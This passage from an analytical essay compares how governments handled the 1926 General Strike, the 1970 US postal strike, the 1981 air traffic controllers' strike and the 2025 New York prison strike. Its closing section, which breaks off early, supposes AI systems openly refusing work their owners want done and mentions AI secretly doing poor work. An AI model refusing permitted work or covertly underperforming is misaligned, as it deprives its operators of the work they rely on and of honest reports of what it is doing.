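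The strike is therefore at most a distant cause of the staffing problems of 2025 and 2026. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) attributes the drop in hiring and the rise in departures to lapses in government funding during the 2010s and to the COVID-19 pandemic. According to NATCA's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing* (2024), the FAA lowered its hiring target for fiscal 2019 from 1,431 to 907 after a 35-day government shutdown, and its target for 2021 from 910 to 500 because of the pandemic. Together, these cuts removed 934 planned recruits, more than a year and a half of hiring at the steady rate. The pandemic also delayed existing trainees by interrupting on-the-job training.

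Hiring has increased every year since 2021, but recruits still need years to qualify. In its 2025 report, GAO urged the FAA to set goals for its hiring process and to use its recruitment and training data to improve that process. In May 2026 the Department of Transportation told GAO that it agreed with the data recommendation and had built a dashboard to track hiring and training.

The 1981 strike may still lead to another, smaller wave of departures. Anyone hired in 2007 to replace a retiring controller will reach 25 years' service in 2032, and some will be able to leave from 2027, at age 50 with 20 years' service. The size of that wave will depend on how evenly the FAA spread its hiring as the post-strike controllers retired.

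## Rationing the service and how much disruption the public accepted

Substitutes never restored full service in any of the three strikes. Governments closed part of the gap by reducing demand. They moved the most urgent traffic first, refused some of the rest, and asked people to do without.

### Food first in 1926

The British government gave food priority for lorries, ships and volunteers. According to the University of Warwick, on the first day of the General Strike two warships landed food in Liverpool and workmen put up temporary buildings in Hyde Park for a distribution centre. The trade minister called on an emergency committee to take control of London's milk, which, unlike flour, could not be stored for a week.

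Ministers also worried that shortages would raise prices and leave the poor with the least food. By 5 May the government had agreed prices with the heads of the main London food trades, except the American interests that controlled chilled beef.

The strikers protected food supplies too. The TUC had told food distributors to stay at work, and The National Archives notes that unions advised their members to let essential supplies through. Deliveries ran late, but neither side tested how much hunger the public would accept.

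Coal had no such protection. The mines had closed and goods trains ran at 2 or 3 percent of normal, so power stations and households depended mainly on stocks. The strike was too short to show how long those stocks would have lasted.

The Cabinet heard on 5 May that horse racing had already stopped, and agreed that cricket should continue. The most likely reason is transport, because a race meeting needed horses and large crowds brought from a distance.

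Ministers were more willing to let news run short than any other service. With no national newspapers on sale, the BBC broadcast regular bulletins and the government's appeals for volunteers, but the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, could not get permission to broadcast a statement. Churchill edited the government's own paper, the *British Gazette*. The government also took control of paper supplies to limit the printing of the TUC's *British Worker*. It presumably needed some of the paper itself, but rationing it also helped the government argue its case.

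### Keeping mail out of New York

On the first morning of the 1970 postal strike, the Post Office placed a national embargo on mail for the New York area. It also stopped collecting mail there and sealed the street boxes and the chutes in office lobbies so that letters would not pile up unguarded. According to the day-by-day account in the US Army report, the department also diverted bulk and international mail already on its way. On 19 March it extended the embargo to northern New Jersey.

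Under an embargo, unsent mail stays with the senders instead of piling up in post offices. Without one, a week of ordinary posting in New York would have left 245 million pieces waiting. At the rate the servicemen sorted letters, they would have needed four weeks to clear them, even if nobody had posted anything new. Elsewhere the embargo left sorters with nothing to do. On 24 March Philadelphia reported that it was fully staffed with clerks but had no mail.

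The Post Office opened three ways around the embargo:

- On 21 March it extended the suspension of its letter monopoly, which had begun in New York City on the first day, to every embargoed area.
- From 23 March it ran a courier service to six major strike areas for the government's most urgent mail.
- On 23 March the Postmaster General asked the public to post only essential items.

Private carriers had little time to use their new freedom. The Post Office announced on 25 March that its monopoly would return on the 27th, nine days after the first suspension. A bank could send messengers across Manhattan at a day's notice, but no firm could have built a delivery network in nine days, or would have wanted to without knowing how long it would be allowed to operate. The appeal for restraint had even less time to work, because most strikers returned to work within two days.

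The department then lifted the embargo in stages. It no longer covered Chicago, Detroit and Milwaukee on 24 March, and that evening New York began to receive priority mail again from the Northeast and the Middle Atlantic states. On the 25th the department again accepted first-class and airmail letters nationwide if they carried a ZIP code, the numerical postcode that made sorting easier. It resumed registered, certified and special delivery mail to and from New York City on the 26th.

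### How flow control cut traffic

In August 1981 the FAA rationed air travel by restricting flights through flow control. According to *A System in Turmoil*, a chapter of the FAA's official history, controllers kept aircraft flying on instruments up to 30 miles apart along their routes and held others on the ground to preserve that spacing.

The spacing between aircraft limits traffic. When aircraft fly in line at 480 knots and at the same height, 96 an hour can pass a given point if they are five miles apart, but only 16 if they are 30 miles apart. The wider spacing leaves the controller far fewer aircraft to watch, but the rest have to wait, take another route or stay on the ground.

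The cuts also varied by the hour. In the second week, Magnuson reported in *The Skies Grow Friendlier* that La Guardia airport in New York had to lose 27 percent of its flights between 7 and 8 in the morning and 49 percent in the next hour. At O'Hare in Chicago the heaviest cut, 60 percent, fell between 7 and 8 in the evening. Each airline chose which flights to drop, and dropped the least profitable.

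As a result, passengers lost less than you would expect from the number of flights cancelled. Suppose an airline runs four flights a day between two cities, each with 100 seats and 60 passengers. If it cancels one, the other three have 300 seats for the same 240 people. Everyone can still travel, though some at a less convenient time.

### How many flights the strike stopped

Accounts of August 1981 differ widely on how many flights were lost, mostly because they describe different days, places or kinds of aircraft. The FAA's figure of 35 percent lost on the first day, 3 August, agrees with *Time*'s report that 65 percent of airline flights operated as scheduled.

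The 50 percent figure comes from the Flow Control 50 order, which made airlines cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. *Airways*, an aviation magazine, points out that 50 percent was never a national rate. The FAA's history dates the order to 5 August, while *Time* places it at the end of that week, perhaps because airlines needed a few days to revise their timetables. The encyclopedia entry *Air Traffic Controller Strike* describes a temporary cut of one third, which is close to the first two days' losses.

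| Share of flights lost | When | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 August | Airline flights nationwide | FAA, Magnuson |
| 33%, 28%, 17% | 4, 5 and 6 August | Airline flights nationwide, by day | Magnuson |
| About 50% | Ordered 5 August | Peak-hour airline flights at 22 airports | FAA |
| About 25% | Second week | Airline flights nationwide | Magnuson |
| About 65% | Second week | Private and corporate flights seeking service from control centres | Magnuson |

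The FAA's worst-case forecast in 1980 was a loss of 60 to 65 percent of airline traffic. On the first evening of the 1981 strike, the agency estimated that 70 percent of controllers were absent.

The national cut of 25 percent and the peak-hour cut of 50 percent are compatible. If about half of all airline flights used one of the 22 airports at a busy time, halving those flights would cut the national total by a quarter.

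Service apparently got worse after Thursday 6 August, when 83 percent of flights operated. Unless that figure counted only the flights still in the timetable, the FAA gave up some traffic to make the rest dependable. Ultimate70s' *Saturday August 8, 1981* (1981), a digest of that day's *New York Times*, reports that last-minute cancellations had fallen to "virtually nothing". Travellers can plan around a flight removed from the timetable much more easily than one cancelled while they are at the airport.

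### Who gave up their place in the sky

Medical emergencies, presidential flights, flights carrying critical FAA staff and essential military flights came first. Airlines came next, and private aviation came last. Magnuson reported that private and corporate aircraft normally accounted for about 44 percent of controllers' workload and that the FAA was accepting only about 35 percent of their usual traffic.

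If workload fell in proportion to the number of flights, the limits on private flying removed about 29 percent of the controllers' total work. A 25 percent cut in airline flights would have removed at most 14 percent, because airline and military flights together made up 56 percent of that work. The public heard mainly about cancelled airline flights, but the limits on private flying probably freed twice as much of the controllers' time.

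Small aircraft bore most of this burden. The FAA's early ban on instrument flying applied to aircraft of 12,500 pounds or less, and the agency also kept pilots flying by sight out of the airspace around the busiest airports. AIN's *Flashback* (2022), which reprints a 1981 trade newspaper report, says the agency lifted the instrument ban on 17 August after "an avalanche of protests". The same newspaper telephoned companies with larger aircraft and found that their flying had returned to near normal after a day or two. So many pilots flew by sight outside controlled airspace that some controllers were alarmed.

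In October the FAA began requiring reservations for private flights on instruments. The agency based the number of reservations on 1980 traffic, reduced to match its staffing. It changed the rules within two weeks because some users felt they were not getting a fair share.

Rationing airline flights took more staff. By the autumn about 20 FAA employees were working full time on airline schedules, according to *World* (1982), the agency's staff magazine. They dealt with more than 400 carriers and, at first, as many as 200 requests a day. An analyst wrote a paper on each request, and a traffic specialist checked it against the number of flights each airport could handle in the hour concerned.

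A few airlines tried to cheat by listing flights in the industry's published timetable without telling the FAA, and others informed on their competitors. Members of Congress called to request slots for airlines in their districts, and Donald Segner, the official in charge, explained that any extra slot would have to come from another airline. One afternoon a visiting football team nearly forfeited its game while waiting in a chartered plane for permission to fly to Washington.

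The FAA allocated slots according to past schedules. It first used each hour's average traffic from the first half of 1981, then switched to the timetable of 1 September after participants at a public meeting agreed that this would be fairer to most airlines. Any such rule favours airlines that already have many flights. Dollars & Sense argued that it could kill the new low-fare airlines, which had been growing quickly and flew at busy times from major airports. It also argued that established airlines got a two-year rest from competition and could drop their worst routes and blame the strikers.

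The magazine was hostile to the government's handling of the strike, and its 1981 prediction isn't evidence of what later happened to those airlines. But its reasoning helps explain why the big carriers cooperated. A company that loses a quarter of its flights is better off if its competitors lose at least as much and no new competitors can enter the market.

### The long return to normal schedules

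The limit at the 22 airports rose from 50 percent of peak-hour traffic to 75 percent, and by mid-September the airlines were flying as much as 84 percent there. Helms, the head of the FAA, then ordered a 5 percent cut from the December timetable. He wanted to leave a margin for winter weather and to shorten the hours of the controllers, who could not return to a normal week at the higher traffic level.

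*Air Traffic Controller Strike* describes significant disruption to airline schedules in the summer and autumn of 1984, after the last restrictions had ended, and links it to the shortage of fully skilled controllers. The restrictions had hidden the shortage by preventing airlines from scheduling more flights than the system could handle on time.

### What the disruption cost

The airlines reported losses of nearly $30 million a day in the second week of the controllers' strike. According to Butterworth and colleagues, air transport was then a $30 billion-a-year business, or about $82 million a day. If the airlines meant lost revenue, they were losing more than a third of it while flying three-quarters of their schedule. That is plausible because the remaining planes were not full, but the share was probably somewhat lower, since revenue was higher than average in August.

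In late July the FAA had put the cost of the union's demands at $681 million. At $30 million a day, the airlines would have lost that much in about 23 days, so settling might have been cheaper. But the airlines bore most of the losses, and taxpayers would have paid for the settlement. The government also feared that other federal unions would make similar demands.

Freight was almost unaffected. Some 10,000 tons of cargo went by air each day, mostly at night, when the airports had capacity to spare.

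The postal strike mostly delayed payments. At an interest rate of 8 percent, receiving $3 million a week late costs a company about $4,600, and a company like Consolidated Edison also paid its own bills late. Customers still owed their bills when the mail was late, whereas an airline can never sell the seats on a cancelled flight. The delay did most harm to people without savings, such as pensioners who could not wait a week for a cheque.

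The cost of the General Strike to British trade is the hardest to isolate because annual output and export figures for 1926 also reflect the much longer coal stoppage. The government's direct cost of £433,000 excludes lost wages and business.

### Alternatives, sympathy and fear

People may put up with a strike because they can manage without the service or because they want the strikers to lose. Those who support the government can accept hardship for a while, but those who rely on alternatives stop tolerating the strike when the alternatives run out.

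American travellers in 1981 had alternatives. In the first days of the strike they crowded bus counters, jammed the switchboards of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and queued for hire cars in city centres. Business travellers chartered planes, but the FAA gave charters a lower priority than scheduled airlines. By the end of the week the crowds had left the airports, and the airlines had more seats than passengers, even with their reduced schedules.

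The strike was much harder on transatlantic passengers, whose only alternative was a ship, than on domestic travellers, who could drive. Some transatlantic passengers camped in terminals during the first week. In the second, Canadian controllers refused for two days to handle flights between the United States and Europe, which brought chaos to airports in New York, Boston, London and Rome. Aviation Week (1981) argued that foreign controllers felt obliged to join in because the American strike had been so ineffective in its first week. Governments worked quickly to stop their boycotts.

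Seats were also empty because people stayed at home. *Time* thought that millions of potential passengers were doing so, apparently because they doubted that flying was safe or did not trust the timetable. Their absence made the controllers' work easier, but it did not mean they accepted a worse service, and the airlines still lost their fares.

Many Americans sided with Reagan. *Time* reported little public sympathy for well-paid federal employees who were breaking the law. Butterworth and colleagues attribute this to the union's demand for a $10,000 raise, which the press and the government emphasized. Both accounts are judgments rather than measurements of public opinion.

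A Roper poll comes closer to measuring how much disruption the public accepted. The FAA (1982) summarized it in a staff newsletter dated 11 January, five months after the walkout. Three in four respondents were not concerned about safety, four in five were not bothered by delays and cancellations, and six in seven were not worried about getting the flights they wanted. The proportions were higher among frequent flyers.

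These answers are about inconvenience and do not show which side people supported. The newsletter does not quote the questions, and the FAA had an incentive to publicize a good result. The system had recovered much of its traffic by the time Roper did the poll, so the poll is weak evidence about the first week. If Roper questioned only people who were still flying, it missed those who had given up flying.

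Modern opinion polling did not exist in 1926, so British opinion of the strike has to be inferred from what people did. The number of volunteers shows strong support for the government in part of the middle and upper classes. But a clerk who walked five miles to his office might have sympathized with the miners and needed his wages. The behavior of postal customers in 1970 is even weaker evidence of opinion, because sealed mailboxes stopped New Yorkers from posting letters whatever they thought of the strike.

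### The flight cuts of November 2025

The FAA rationed flights again during the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, when a budget dispute left controllers working without pay. It ordered airlines to cancel 4 percent of flights at 40 major airports, rising to 10 percent over seven days. Flightradar24's *US orders airlines to cancel 10% of flights* estimated that the order could cancel more than 4,000 flights a day. The agency also restricted business and private aviation at some of the airports.

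On 14 November the FAA reduced the cuts to 3 percent because fewer facilities were reporting staff shortages, and it lifted all the restrictions from the morning of 17 November.

The largest cut planned in 2025 was a fifth the size of the one the FAA ordered at its busiest airports in 1981. Most controllers were still at work in 2025, and the agency cut flights to keep a margin of safety, so the size of the cuts reflected its caution more than the public's patience. Opposition to the strikers was one reason people tolerated the cuts in 1981, but in 2025 there were no strikers to oppose. The restrictions ended ten days before Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel periods of the American year, so passengers did not face cuts when their patience would have been tested most.

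## How each strike ended and what it cost afterwards

Rationing and substitute labour gave all three governments time, but neither could end a strike. In 1926 union leaders called off the strike. In 1970 the strikers went back to work once the government had agreed to talk to them. In 1981 the government dismissed the strikers and never reached a settlement with them.

### The TUC's way out in 1926

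In the last days of the strike, the TUC's leaders met privately with Sir Herbert Samuel, who had chaired the Royal Commission on the coal industry. He wrote a memorandum proposing new negotiations, a temporary renewal of the subsidy, a national board to settle miners' wages, and no wage cuts until the industry had firmly committed itself to reorganizing. He told the TUC's leaders that he could not speak for the government. The miners' leaders rejected the memorandum because it still led to lower wages. The TUC accepted it anyway as a way to end the strike, and on 12 May its leaders told Baldwin at Downing Street that it was over. Baldwin made no commitment to Samuel's proposals.

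The strike was still holding. Almost every engine driver was out, and the TUC had just called out engineering and shipyard workers too. But the TUC had no realistic terms for a settlement. It had called the strike to protect the miners' pay, the miners would accept no cut, and the government would not negotiate until the strike ended. Each further day drained the unions' funds and raised the risk of violence. The TUC's leaders had never wanted a general strike, and they would take much of the blame for any violence. Samuel's memorandum let them claim to have secured something for the miners.

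The leaders also faced a legal threat. Unions and their officials normally could not be sued for damages over a trade dispute. On the third day of the strike Sir John Simon, a barrister and Liberal MP, told Parliament that a general strike was not a trade dispute, so its organizers were liable "to the uttermost farthing" of what they owned. Law Gazette reports that Baldwin's government pressed the BBC to read this speech out, although ministers were lukewarm about it and feared that it would complicate their plans for anti-strike legislation.

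On 11 May Mr Justice Astbury agreed with Simon while ruling on a dispute inside a seamen's union. He didn't need to settle the point to decide the case, so his remark bound no other court. The TUC gave in the next day, but its leaders had already been talking to Samuel for several days, so the ruling can at most have hurried them.

The government announced that it could not compel employers to take every striker back. Some employers offered men their old jobs at lower pay or on condition that they left their union. Many workers refused, and about 100,000 more people were on strike on 13 May than on the day before. The railway unions settled on 14 May. They admitted that calling the strike had been a wrongful act and promised not to call another without negotiating first. The companies agreed to take men back as work became available but kept the right to sue the unions for damages.

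Parliament then passed the Trade Disputes and Trade Unions Act 1927. The Act made a strike illegal if it had any object beyond a dispute in the strikers' own industry and was meant to coerce the government, directly or by inflicting hardship on the community. Organizers could go to prison for up to two years, but merely stopping work was not an offence, nor had it been under the emergency regulations of 1926. The Act also barred civil servants from unions affiliated to the TUC. It required union members to opt in before any of their money went to the Labour Party, and the party's affiliated union membership fell by more than a third.

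Britain lost about 8 million working days to strikes in 1925, 162 million in 1926 and just over 1 million in 1927. Defeat, empty union funds and high unemployment explain the drop better than the Trade Disputes and Trade Unions Act, which became law only in July 1927, after a quiet first half of the year. Parliament repealed the Act in 1946, and Britain has not had another general strike.

### What sent the postal workers back in 1970

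Most postal strikers went back within two days of the order that sent soldiers into New York, but the timing doesn't show that the troops ended the strike. The US Army's main chronology dates the return to work outside New York to after Nixon's broadcast on the afternoon of 23 March, but a more detailed city-by-city annex to the same report shows that the return was well under way that morning.

| Place | Monday 23 March, morning, before the broadcast | Tuesday 24 March, morning | Troops sent |
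|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 98% of carriers back | 90% of clerks also back | No |
| Pittsburgh | All carriers back | – | No |
| Los Angeles | Carriers back | 60% of clerks also back | No |
| Denver | 60% of carriers back, clerks out | All back | No |
| Philadelphia | 15% of carriers back | All clerks back | No |
| Chicago | On strike | 93% of carriers and 70% of clerks back | No |
| Detroit | On strike | 90% of carriers and 75% of clerks back | No |
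| New York City | On strike | On strike | Yes, from Monday night |

The movement back to work had begun over the weekend. On Saturday, after Nixon said the government would negotiate once the strike ended, James Rademacher, president of the letter carriers' union, sent telegrams to its 6,500 branches urging them to return. By Sunday night the Post Office had a list of 59 cities where workers had voted to go back. Several branches agreed to return for only five days, and Rademacher promised to call a national strike if talks had produced no contract by then.

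Some strikers may have responded to the threat of troops. Nixon had hinted on Saturday that he might use them, and in Monday's broadcast he said he would send them to other cities if necessary. Most strikers in Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia returned within a day of the broadcast. The Post Office, which had an interest in crediting Nixon, said his appeal had brought back workers in four major cities and 232 smaller offices. In Chicago, however, union leaders had been urging their members since Sunday to return, and workers at several suburban offices had already voted to do so.

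New York is the only place where troops could have had a direct effect. By the morning of 25 March, workers had returned at 164 of the region's 220 striking offices. Soldiers had worked in only 17 offices, so workers returned to at least 147 where no soldiers had worked. The big offices still on strike included the General Post Office, Church Street, Grand Central, Brooklyn and the Bronx, all of which had troops. The offices with troops were among the last to reopen, but this doesn't show that the troops prolonged the strike, because the government sent them where the strikers were most determined.

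The court orders had even less effect, although the department also stopped paying absent workers on the first day. The clearest case of a legal threat coinciding with a return to work was in Toledo, Ohio, where officials served summonses on pickets on 24 March and the letter carriers went back. By then most postal workers elsewhere in the country were already at work.

The offer of talks best explains why the strike ended when it did, and the threat of troops is a plausible second cause. The Postmaster General announced on the evening of 24 March that negotiations would start the next day. McGraw Hill's *The 1970 Postal Workers Wildcat Strike*, which summarizes an account strongly sympathetic to the strikers, reports that pickets in New York heard they would get a 12 percent raise, health benefits and bargaining rights if they went back to work. An earlier deal between Nixon and Rademacher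 would have given them a 5 percent raise and no right to bargain.

The government kept about 10,000 National Guardsmen on call during the first days of the talks. They reported to their armories on weekdays and went home at night. The government released them on 30 March, three days before it made its formal concessions in the settlement.

All federal civilian employees received a 6 percent raise, backdated to December 1969. Postal workers were to get another 8 percent when Congress reorganized the Post Office, for a total of about 14.5 percent. A carrier would reach the top of the scale in eight years instead of 21. The two raises brought the top salary from $8,442 before the strike to roughly $9,660, about $2,000 short of the $11,700 that the New York carriers had wanted.

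Nixon also got postal reform. Before the strike, he had offered to support a raise only alongside a plan to turn the Post Office into an independent public corporation, and the plan was stuck in Congress. The Postal Reorganization Act of August 1970 created the United States Postal Service, which took over in July 1971. The government dismissed nobody for striking, and the act gave the unions the right to bargain over pay, with binding arbitration if talks failed, but it kept the ban on strikes.

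### The dismissals of 1981

Reagan announced his ultimatum on the morning of 3 August 1981, a few hours after the controllers walked out. ABA Journal dates it to 4 August and reports that he demanded the controllers return the next day, but McCartin, in *Remembering the day the strike died, 25 years ago*, writes that he gave them 48 hours. Since the deadline was 5 August, a 48-hour ultimatum must date from the 3rd.

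The government went after the union's money at the same time. Federal judges found PATCO in contempt of court orders against the strike and imposed fines that rose to $1 million a day. The union's strike fund of about $3.5 million would have covered less than four days of fines at that rate, and a court froze it. Prosecutors charged a small number of local leaders, some of whom went to jail. The union filed for bankruptcy, but the fines did not restore any flights. Most of the strikers ignored the court orders, as the postal workers had in 1970.

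Dismissal, by contrast, did not depend on the strikers' cooperation. The government no longer had to negotiate with them or get them back to work, but it gave up two-thirds of its trained controllers and needed about ten years to replace them.

The flight cuts suited the airlines, so they had less reason to demand a settlement. They had lost $180 million in the first quarter of 1981, before the strike, and Dollars & Sense attributed this partly to their rush into unprofitable routes after deregulation in 1978.

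Reagan at first barred the strikers from all federal jobs. In December 1981 he allowed them to apply to other agencies but not to the FAA. Some appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. By the usual count, about 440, or 4 percent of those dismissed, won their jobs back. President Clinton lifted the FAA ban on 12 August 1993.

The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees unions in the federal government, decertified PATCO on 22 October 1981. Controllers still complained about long hours and harsh management, and in 1987 the new workforce voted to form another union, NATCA. The government therefore gained about six years without a controllers' union. The ban on strikes remained, and no controllers' union has defied it since.

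### Did the dismissals reduce later strikes?

Americans went on strike far less in the 1980s than in the 1970s. McCartin argues that prominent private employers followed Reagan's example and permanently replaced their own strikers, and that this sped up the decline of unions. Singh and Jain, who study labour relations, report the same argument but attribute it to "some commentators". The argument holds only if the dismissals made employers more willing to replace strikers, and this in turn made unions less willing to strike.

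Private employers had replaced strikers long before Reagan did, and the Supreme Court had allowed them to replace workers who struck over pay since 1938. The practice had once been common. One study of New York strikes found that employers used replacements in 61 percent of them between 1881 and 1886, but in only 1.5 percent between 1926 and 1931. If the controllers' strike mattered, it did so by changing what employers thought they could get away with.

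*The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (Cramton and Tracy, 1998) covers 3,129 contract negotiations in the 1980s, each involving at least 1,000 workers. Cramton and Tracy searched newspapers for evidence of replacements in the 312 negotiations that led to strikes. Employers had hired replacements in 14 percent of the strikes, about half of them permanently.

The two economists then estimated each union's risk of replacement from factors the union could observe in advance, such as its members' experience and the local job market. An extra 2.2 years of average experience lowered the risk by 8 percentage points, which fits the idea that skill makes strikers harder to replace. Other things equal, the risk was about 9 points higher for contracts that expired after the controllers' dismissal.

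A union whose contract has expired can stage a holdout instead of a strike, working under the old contract while it bargains and perhaps slowing the work down. Cramton and Tracy found that unions facing a higher risk of replacement chose holdouts more often, which reduced the number of strikes. But because a holdout costs both sides less than a strike, disputes also became more common, which tended to increase the number of strikes.

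The table shows their estimates for 1982 to 1989 and what they calculated would have happened if the risk of replacement had stayed at its earlier level.

| | Estimated for 1982–89 | With the earlier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of replacement in a strike | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| Negotiations that led to a dispute | 54.5% | 49.2% |
| Disputes that led to a strike | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Negotiations that led to a strike | 11.8% | 12.6% |

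The last row comes from a separate estimate, so multiplying the two rows above it gives different figures, 9.9 and 11.3 percent, which imply a somewhat larger effect. On either calculation, the greater risk of replacement reduced strikes by only about one per hundred negotiations. Total strike activity in the 1980s was less than half its 1970s level. If strikes per negotiation also fell by more than half, replacement risk explains at most about a tenth of the drop. Cramton and Tracy could not rule out that the true effect on strikes was zero.

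Even this small effect might not be due to Reagan. The study compares contracts that expired before and after the autumn of 1981, with few in the earlier group. Anything else that made employers bolder around then, such as the severe recession that had just begun, could produce the same result. Cramton and Tracy controlled for unemployment and conditions in each industry, but they could not measure employers' mood directly.

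Estimates of how a ban on replacement workers would affect strikes also vary widely. Cramton and Tracy calculated that a ban would have raised the share of negotiations ending in strikes by 1.4 percentage points. An earlier version of *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* put the increase at 3 points for 1982 to 1989. In Canada, where three provinces banned replacements, Cramton and two colleagues found an increase of 16 points. Their data ended in March 1993, so the Canadian result must rest almost entirely on Quebec, which passed its ban in 1977. The Canadian bans also stopped employers from using managers to keep operating, which the American proposals did not. Managers were the FAA's best substitutes in 1981.

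The decline in strikes has other strong explanations. Strikes involving at least 1,000 workers had already fallen from 424 in 1974 to 187 in 1980. Unemployment then reached its highest level since the 1930s, which made striking riskier whether or not the employer hired replacements. Imports and deregulation weakened unions in manufacturing, trucking and air travel, and falling inflation left unions and employers with less to dispute. The share of disputes that became strikes was 13 percentage points lower after 1981 than before, but economic conditions accounted for more than 5 of those points.

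*The Impact of Post-PATCO Labor Relations on U.S. Union Wages* uses a Phillips curve, an equation that predicts wage growth from unemployment and other economic conditions. Starting around the time of the strike, union wages grew more slowly than the equation predicted. This is consistent with weaker unions, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the dismissals or other events in 1981 caused the slower growth.

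Strikes against private employers in Cramton and Tracy's sample lasted longer when the employer hired replacements. The average was 32 days without replacements, 70 days with temporary ones and 217 with permanent ones. Part of this gap arises because employers are more likely to hire replacements when a strike drags on, and because some of the longest "strikes" were really cases where bargaining had stopped. Firms operated at 67 percent of capacity with temporary replacements and 56 percent with permanent ones, against 43 percent without any.

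The dismissals probably had their clearest effect on federal employees, because no large group of them has struck since 1981. But such strikes were already rare, and the 1970 settlement had given postal workers another way to win raises.

### New York's prison officers, 2025

When New York prison officers began a wildcat strike in February 2025, the state government combined the methods of 1970 and 1981. It brought in the National Guard, offered concessions, and dismissed officers who remained on strike.

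The strike started at two prisons on 17 February. The officers complained of staff shortages, violence and mandatory overtime, which in some prisons meant 24-hour shifts. They also wanted the state to repeal the HALT law, which limits solitary confinement. Advocates for prisoners pointed to another possible motive, the charges prosecutors had just brought against ten officers over the fatal beating of Robert Brooks, a prisoner. State law forbids most public employees to strike.

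The number of strikers is uncertain. WJFF's *The Local Edition*, a radio report, gives more than 4,000. The Marshall Project (2025) refers to "13,000-plus striking guards", but New York employed only about 13,500 officers and sergeants before the strike, so the 13,000 figure probably describes the whole workforce. Accounts of the controllers' strike contain a similar mistake.

Governor Kathy Hochul first ordered about 1,400 Guard members into the prisons. The strike affected 42 of 45 prisons, and the state eventually mobilized more than 8,200 Guard members (Durr, Schneider and Sutton, 2025, *Over 8200 New York Guard Soldiers and Airmen on duty*). At the peak, according to the National Guard, 6,846 were on duty, more than 5,300 of them inside the prisons. They counted prisoners, delivered meals and watched cell blocks. The state had a five-day course to teach them the basics.

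The Guard could cover the prisons with fewer people partly because the state reduced the work. It stopped or restricted visits and kept most prisoners locked in their cells. The Legal Aid Society's *I'm Just Collateral Damage* (2025) describes inadequate meals, missed showers and a lack of medical and mental health care. The Society represents prisoners and based the report on their complaints, so it can't show how common these conditions were. Prisoners couldn't go elsewhere and had little power to press their complaints, so the government could cut their services much further than it could have cut air travel.

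At least nine prisoners died during the strike, according to WXXI News' *Report catalogs rise in New York state prison problems* (2026). One was Messiah Nantwi, and prosecutors charged ten guards at a prison near Utica in his killing. Some prisoners would normally die over three weeks in a system holding tens of thousands of people, so the total alone doesn't show how many deaths the strike caused.

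The state and the union agreed to increase overtime pay and suspend parts of the HALT law for 90 days (Straight Arrow News, *New York fires more than 2,000 corrections officers as prison strike ends*). On 10 March, after 22 days, the prisons commissioner declared the strike over because enough officers had returned, and the state dismissed more than 2,000 who had not (Fortune, 2025). It also barred them from other public jobs. As in 1970, the government made its deal with a union that had not called the strike, but this time it punished the officers who rejected it.

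Nieberg (2026), in *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards*, reports 3,000 dismissals, but staffing records fit 2,000 better. Subtracting 2,000 dismissals and nearly 800 retirements from 13,500 officers and sergeants, then adding the roughly 400 new recruits who had not resigned by the end of 2025, gives about 11,100. With 3,000 dismissals, the total would be about 10,100. The actual number in early 2026 was 10,919, according to Corrections1, a news site for prison staff.

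The state had wanted 14,600 officers and sergeants even before the strike. Nearly a year later it was still about a quarter short. WAMC's *NY prisons still staffed by National Guard amid ongoing vacancies* (2026) reports 4,600 unfilled posts, which would be nearly a third. WXXI News' *NY's prison system is in crisis* (2026) gives a vacancy rate of 56 percent that October. That figure must cover other staff or be wrong, because if it applied only to officers and sergeants, the 10,919 employed would imply almost 25,000 posts.

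Recruitment has gone slowly. Hochul lowered the minimum age, added incentives and changed pensions, and the number of academy graduates rose by more than 40 percent in 2025. But over 250 of the more than 660 recruits assigned to prisons had resigned by the end of the year. The officers had struck partly over staff shortages, and the dismissals made the shortages worse for those who went back.

The Guard therefore stayed, and about 2,600 members were still in the prisons in August 2026, seventeen months after the strike ended. The mandatory deployment became voluntary in April 2025, and each member received a bonus of $4,000 a month. Nieberg reports that over 8,000 Guard members worked more than 800,000 hours. That total probably covers only the strike and its immediate aftermath, because 3,000 people working 40 hours a week would have exceeded it in seven weeks.

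Hochul put the cost of the Guard deployment at over $100 million a month at its height. In April 2025, when 4,400 troops were serving, she said it was "well over $10 million" a month, according to the Marshall Project. That can't be the full cost, since the troops' bonuses alone would have come to $17.6 million. Corrections1 reports an estimate from one lawmaker's office that the deployment was still costing $50 million a month in the summer of 2026, or about $19,000 for each Guard member. WXXI News puts the total by October 2026 at more than $1 billion.

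Overtime also cost the state about $260 million more in 2025 than in 2024. Prison employees earned $709 million in overtime in 2025, according to Corrections1, up 58 percent, although they worked only 17 percent more overtime hours. Average pay per overtime hour rose by about a third, mainly because the state temporarily raised the rate to get officers to work.

The dismissals caused only part of this. The prisons were short of staff before the strike, and many officers hired when the prison population was growing in the 1990s had reached 25 years' service and could retire on a full pension. Dismissing 2,000 officers still removed about 15 percent of the workforce. Their temporary substitutes needed only a five-day course, but the state has not found enough people willing to do the job permanently.

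Drantch (2026), in *Hochul, Martuscello facing class action lawsuit*, reports that four former officers filed a class action against the governor and the prisons commissioner twenty months after the state dismissed them.

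## What could replace AI systems that stopped work

New York could not quickly replace the prison officers it dismissed in 2025, whereas a company whose AI systems refused to work could start new copies within minutes. But the new copies would be identical to the ones that had stopped, so they might refuse too.

### What counts as an AI work stoppage

An AI work stoppage is an open refusal to work by many running systems, so an outage does not count as one. On 2 November 2026, users of Instinct, an AI assistant that people text through WhatsApp, got no replies for part of the morning. The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026) reports that a configuration error had interrupted payments to one of Instinct's suppliers. The assistant had not refused to work, and it worked again once the company fixed the error.

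In a stoppage, AI systems openly refuse work that they are able to do and that their owner wants done. A company that pauses its own systems has not suffered a stoppage, because it can resume when it likes. Nor has a company whose model declines to help build a weapon, since the company trained it to decline. Secretly doing poor work doesn't count either, though it might cause more damage, because the owner wouldn't know to look for a substitute.

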